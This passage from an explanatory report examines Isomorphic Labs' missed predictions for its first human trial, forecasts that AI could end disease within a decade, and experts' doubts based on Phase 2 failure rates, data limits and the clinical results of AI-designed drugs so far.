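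DeepMind was fairly modest about the result, except in the title, which used the figure of a billion. That is the number of people at risk, while the most severe form of the disease has 50,000 to 90,000 new cases a year. DeepMind wrote that the work showed that AlphaFold can "lower a barrier" in drug research, and that the molecule had a long way to go before becoming a treatment, "if it ever gets there". Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute had also urged caution at the start, telling BBC News that many other aspects of drug development may lack the data that AI needs.

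No outcome for the molecule seems to have been published since then. When Hassabis and Jumper won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, DNDi congratulated them and described itself as an early adopter that had used AlphaFold to find ways to accelerate drug discovery for both diseases. It did not credit any candidate drug to AlphaFold. DNDi has a new oral treatment for leishmaniasis, LXE408, in trials, and its conference programme, *@ASTMH 2026* (2026), lists Phase 2 results from Ethiopia. But LXE408 blocks the parasite's machinery for breaking down proteins, so it is not the molecule that Barrett studied.

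Isomorphic doesn't appear to have taken part in this collaboration, which began before Alphabet launched the company. DNDi and DeepMind both describe the work as DeepMind's, and Isomorphic lists only the four drug companies as partners.

### What Isomorphic keeps private

Isomorphic has published the size of its funding rounds, the names of its partners and the main terms of its first two deals. It has also announced "positive preclinical results" in its own cancer and immunology programmes and in its work with partners. That phrase could cover anything from a molecule binding well in a dish to months of safety tests in animals. MoveTheNeedle.news pointed out that the company released no data with the announcement and did not identify the candidate it would test first.

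Isomorphic's announcements also leave out the partners' targets and the molecules designed for them. Even the project it has described most fully is identified only by a code name, "Target D". Drug companies often hide such details from competitors, so the secrecy isn't a bad sign in itself. But Isomorphic could publish some numbers directly relevant to its claim of faster design without revealing much to competitors, such as how many compounds its chemists make in a typical programme, or how many months pass between choosing a target and choosing a candidate.

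A reported milestone payment from Lilly or Novartis would also be evidence of progress, because the partner would have to agree that Isomorphic had met a goal. None of the three funding announcements mentions one. When Jaderberg said in May 2026 that the engine was "hitting key milestones", he was talking about the internal programmes, for which Isomorphic sets its own goals.

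## When did they say trials would begin and disease be solved, and how have the predictions fared?

Hassabis first predicted that Isomorphic would begin human trials by the end of 2025. The company missed that date, and he then predicted the end of 2026. By late November 2026, it had not announced that anyone had taken one of its drugs, and it couldn't easily have kept a first trial private. Hassabis has also predicted that AI might end disease within about a decade, or by roughly 2035.

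### The first human trial

In 2025, Hassabis said Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Murdoch told Nolan that July, "We're staffing up now. We're getting very close." Beaney reported in *Isomorphic Labs prepares to launch trials for AI-designed drugs* (2025) that the company planned to start with cancer drugs.

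At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis moved the date back a year. In October, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) relayed a report from The Pharma Letter, a trade publication, that Isomorphic planned to file its first IND and begin its first human trial before the end of the year. Several of its candidates for cancer and immune diseases were undergoing the studies required for that filing.

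| Date | Source of the prediction | First human trial | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Hassabis, founding post | No date | |
| 2025 | Hassabis | By the end of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Murdoch | "Very close" | No trial announced 16 months later |
| 20 January 2026 | Hassabis, at Davos | By the end of 2026 | No trial announced |
| October 2026 | The Pharma Letter, relayed by 澎湃新闻 | IND and trial by the end of 2026 | Neither announced |
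| 17 November 2026 | Isomorphic's funding announcement | No date | |

The last announcement gives no start date, which is a little odd only six weeks before the deadline. Isomorphic Labs wrote that its preclinical results were "setting the stage for clinical entry". The missing date doesn't prove there will be another delay, since a company might well keep quiet until it had dosed its first patient. But the US regulator normally has 30 days after a filing to object before a trial can begin, so Isomorphic would have needed to file by about 1 December to dose a patient in 2026. It could also start in another country, under different rules.

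Neither the Reuters story nor the company's announcements of November 2025 and November 2026 give a reason for the first delay. Ordinary explanations include a candidate harming animals or being hard to manufacture. The chemists may also have found a better molecule and started over with it, which would be a good sign for the engine. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, so the delay is weak evidence about the quality of the drugs.

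Hassabis was predicting less than a year ahead about his own company, with better information than anyone else, and he was wrong by at least eleven months. That is a reason to put less weight on his forecasts about the next ten years, which depend on many things he doesn't control.

The delay may also show which stages of drug development take the most time. If Isomorphic already had its candidates when Murdoch said it was very close, most of what remained was laboratory work, animal studies and paperwork, which a faster design engine doesn't speed up much.

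Isomorphic is now five years old, but it spent much of that time building its drug design engine, so its age doesn't imply that designing a drug takes five years. Other AI companies are well ahead of it in clinical development. Dubach writes that Isomorphic leads on computational benchmarks but trails on clinical progress, and that its competitor Insilico Medicine has more than ten IND approvals across 31 programmes.

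### "Solve all disease"

In 2021, Isomorphic's stated ambition was to find cures for "some" devastating diseases. By March 2025, it was to solve all disease. *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* on 20 April 2025, in which Hassabis gave a rough date. He said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked if he meant the end of disease, Hassabis answered, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so ..."

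This statement contains two maybes and an "or so", so it would be unfair to treat it as a promise for 2035. The company's own documents are vaguer. In November 2025, Isomorphic Labs wrote of its mission to "one day solve all disease", without giving a date. The announcement of the $5 billion round a year later doesn't include that phrase. In it, Hassabis spoke of "tangible impact for patients". This change in wording is probably too small to call a retreat. In an October 2026 interview with The Wall Street Journal, relayed by 澎湃新闻, Hassabis said that health might be where people first feel the benefits of AI directly, and that he saw difficult obstacles but no insurmountable ones.

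Murdoch told Nolan that he hoped one day to name a disease and then "click a button and out pops the design for a ...". He also wanted researchers to be 100% convinced that a drug would work before they tested it in people. At present, about one in fifteen drugs that enter trials wins approval.

If "solve" means that patients can get an effective treatment for every disease, a decade is hardly enough time even for drugs that already exist. At the 10-to-12-year minimum given earlier, a drug that entered preclinical work on the day of the broadcast would reach patients between 2035 and 2037. Drugs for all the other diseases would have to start later and finish by the same time. So for the prediction to come true on this reading, trials as well as drug design would have to be much faster.

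The number of drugs needed is also a problem. If a thousand diseases still lack a good treatment and each needs one new drug, then at a 6.7% success rate companies would have to put about 15,000 programmes into trials. The industry has about 21,000 active programmes, many of them aimed at the same few targets.

The prediction is less implausible if "solve" means only that scientists will understand each disease well enough to design a treatment, because the trials can then come later. But this is a much weaker claim than "the end of disease".

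Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a forecast similar to Hassabis's on 15 August 2026. He wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years, and added that this may sound crazy to biologists. Pearlman, a drug-discovery scientist, points out that the two forecasts are 16 months apart and that "the estimate didn't age a day". The comparison isn't quite fair, because the forecasts come from two people and Amodei's covers only "most" disease. Still, a ten-year forecast that is repeated every year can never be proved wrong, so it would help if forecasters named a year.

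Many people in the drug industry don't believe either forecast. Dogum, an editor who covers the field, is enthusiastic about it, but in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* he is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years. He thinks even a superintelligence couldn't extrapolate enough about biology from what people know now.

### The Phase 2 problem

The best-known case for doubt is a 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, led by Andreas Bender, which calls the evidence of AI's impact in the clinic "disappointingly limited". Co-author Shaywitz (2026) explained the argument in *AI in Drug R&D*. The researchers modelled what would happen if AI improved the speed, cost or success rate of each stage of drug development by the same amount. Raising success in trials helped most, especially around Phase 2. Yet much of the work on AI goes into finding hits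 and ligands, because data is plentiful there.

The pass rates given earlier show why Phase 2 matters so much. Raising the Phase 1 pass rate by ten percentage points would increase a drug's overall chance of approval from 6.7% to 8.1%, while raising the Phase 2 rate by the same amount would increase it from 6.7% to 9.1%.

The paper also notes that public databases contain more than a million ligands, molecules known to be biologically active, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Finding ligands was evidently not drug companies' main obstacle, so a machine that finds them faster may not produce many more medicines. (A defender of Isomorphic could answer that most of those molecules are poor ones, and that the company is trying to design good ones.) Shaywitz adds that genomics and several other real advances did not obviously raise the industry's overall productivity.

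Shaywitz thinks AlphaFold had unusually good conditions because decades of experiments had supplied correct answers to learn from, and proteins fold in similar ways across very different species. Data about disease is messier. The same experiment on the same type of cell can give different results in different laboratories, and a result in cells may not predict what happens in a patient. Derek Lowe, who writes a drug discovery blog for *Science*, made a similar point about the paper. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, quote him as saying that researchers don't know how to clean up such data for AI, and "honestly, we don't even know if it can be".

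Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, makes the most direct case against the idea that AI will soon cure everything. Her August 2026 essay, "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands", divides the work into three parts: finding a mechanism that drives a disease, designing a drug that acts on it, and testing the drug in patients. AI has made the most visible progress on designing drugs, which Koller compares to getting good at making keys, often for the wrong locks.

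DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026) gives Daphne Koller's main figures. From the mid-2010s to 2024, active drug programmes rose from about 11,000 to 21,000, while new targets entering the pipeline each year fell from about 100 to 30. According to Shaywitz, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets.

Koller thinks researchers mainly lack data on cause and effect. Today's largest cell atlases cover hundreds of millions of cells, but mostly record what cells look like when left alone. To choose a target, researchers need to know what happens when they switch a gene off or block a protein. Koller estimates that a fuller causal map of biology would require about 1,000 times more data than now exists. At insitro, an AI system once ranked a target highly, but researchers dropped the target after finding that the supporting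 data couldn't show causation.

Koller's argument is strongest on the choice of targets, but DeepTech深科技 takes it too far in writing that more than 90% of drugs fail in trials because researchers chose the wrong mechanism. Some drugs fail because they are unsafe and others for commercial reasons. Shaywitz notes that Koller, in her own review of the evidence, accepts that a drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the right tissue or because the trial was badly run.

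Koller also has a stake in the argument. Her company, insitro, has raised about $800 million on the idea that better knowledge of disease comes first, and after eight years it was still preparing for its first human trial. Her approach therefore has no more clinical proof than Isomorphic's. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that published her essay, invested in Isomorphic three months later, so it apparently didn't see her argument as a decisive reason not to.

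### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

Other companies have had AI-designed drugs in trials for years, but they are hard to count because there is no agreed definition of an AI-designed drug. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, cites an estimate of more than 173 programmes in clinical development in early 2026 and warns against treating it as authoritative. Beaney cites a database of over 3,000 drugs that companies had developed or repurposed using AI, most of which had not reached trials.

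Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than conventional drugs in Phase 1, though the advantage may not last in later trials. This is roughly what one would expect if AI improved the molecules but not the choice of target. The pattern could also arise because, for example, AI companies run simpler Phase 1 trials or work on safer, well-known targets.

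The most encouraging result is for rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. *AI in pharma the wrong half is winning*, from Diving into Genetics and Genomics, calls the result the first clinical proof of concept for a drug that AI discovered from end to end.

| Drug | Company | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 2a: lung capacity rose by 98.4 mL in 12 weeks and fell on placebo |
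| GV20-0251 | GV20 | Melanoma | Tumours shrank in two patients whose cancer had resisted an earlier immunotherapy |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Did not get past an early-stage trial |

The rentosertib figure is for the high dose. IntuitionLabs reports a fall of 20.3 mL on placebo and the newsletter reports 62 mL, so the gap between the groups was either about 119 mL or 160 mL. Either would be good news for patients, but twelve weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts years. Insilico has registered a larger trial with 320 patients.

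Phase 3 results will matter more. Santoro (2026) writes in ProMarket that 2026 is the first year in which a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase 3. Primack and Rychlewski say that perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI so far is in a Phase 3 trial by Moderna and Merck, where AI helps choose which features of each patient's tumour to target. They add that this is more about decisions for individual patients than about drug development in general. They also report that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and that very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase 2.

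This record is too short to show that AI doesn't help, since a drug that entered trials in 2022 could easily still be in trials. But the big improvement in success rates that Murdoch hoped for hasn't appeared yet.

### Could better models change this?

One of the leaders' three reasonable replies is that better molecules will fail less often, even against the same targets. Nobody knows how many failures a better drug design engine would prevent, so the gain could be modest or large.

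Another reply is that the drugs now in trials are products of older technology. Insilico must have designed rentosertib well before AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, because the Phase 2a results appeared in June 2025. Isomorphic Labs describes IsoDDE as a "new frontier" beyond AlphaFold 3, and its benchmark results support much of that claim. Verge's failure and Insilico's success are therefore poor guides to how Isomorphic's future drugs will perform. But this also means there is no clinical evidence for the new models. If Isomorphic starts its first trial in 2027, a Phase 2 result probably won't come before 2029. The company may not run the Phase 2 trial itself, since in 2025 it planned to license its drugs to others after early-stage trials.

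The most ambitious reply is that AI will soon be able to work out the biology too. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (2026), the tech industry's recent history has raised hopes that more powerful models will make intractable problems solvable. Hassabis now expects artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, within two to three years. He has long said his plan is to solve intelligence first and then use it to solve everything else.

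A "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a change in a gene, could speed up the biology. If it worked, researchers could test targets on a computer before spending years on them. Existing models aren't close to doing this. In a 2025 benchmark described by Diving into Genetics and Genomics, five large models predicted the effects of gene changes no better than simple linear methods. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford thinks current models are mostly looking up similar cases in what biologists already knew.

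A much more capable AI might do better with the same data, for example by connecting findings scattered across millions of papers. Koller doubts this would be enough, because the papers only record experiments people have done, and many of the mechanisms that matter remain unmeasured. AI could help plan and run the missing experiments, but cells would still take time to grow.

Testing a drug takes longer still. If a treatment for Alzheimer's disease works by slowing the decline over several years, researchers have to wait to see the difference. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as a Toyota. According to a chart in Koller's essay, AI can save 11–17% of drug development time.

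If a blood test or scan could reliably show within weeks that a drug was working, trials could end sooner and companies could drop bad drugs earlier. AI might help find such markers, but someone must first check each one against what eventually happens to patients, which takes years. Regulators also need a lot of evidence before they accept a marker in place of actual recovery. Shaywitz, who worked on this at Merck, notes that it is hard for the company that pays for the checking to profit from it, because a proven marker also helps its competitors.

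Trials are also slow for administrative reasons. Bijan Salehizadeh, a biotech investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that the biggest costs come from running Phase 2 and 3 trials at hundreds or thousands of sites. He feared that AI would mostly help with easier jobs, such as statistics and writing documents for regulators. Another investor, Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, expects AI to "fundamentally disrupt the industry", but only once it has more cellular and population data and, eventually, quantum computing. He also wants regulatory reform so that companies can move faster.
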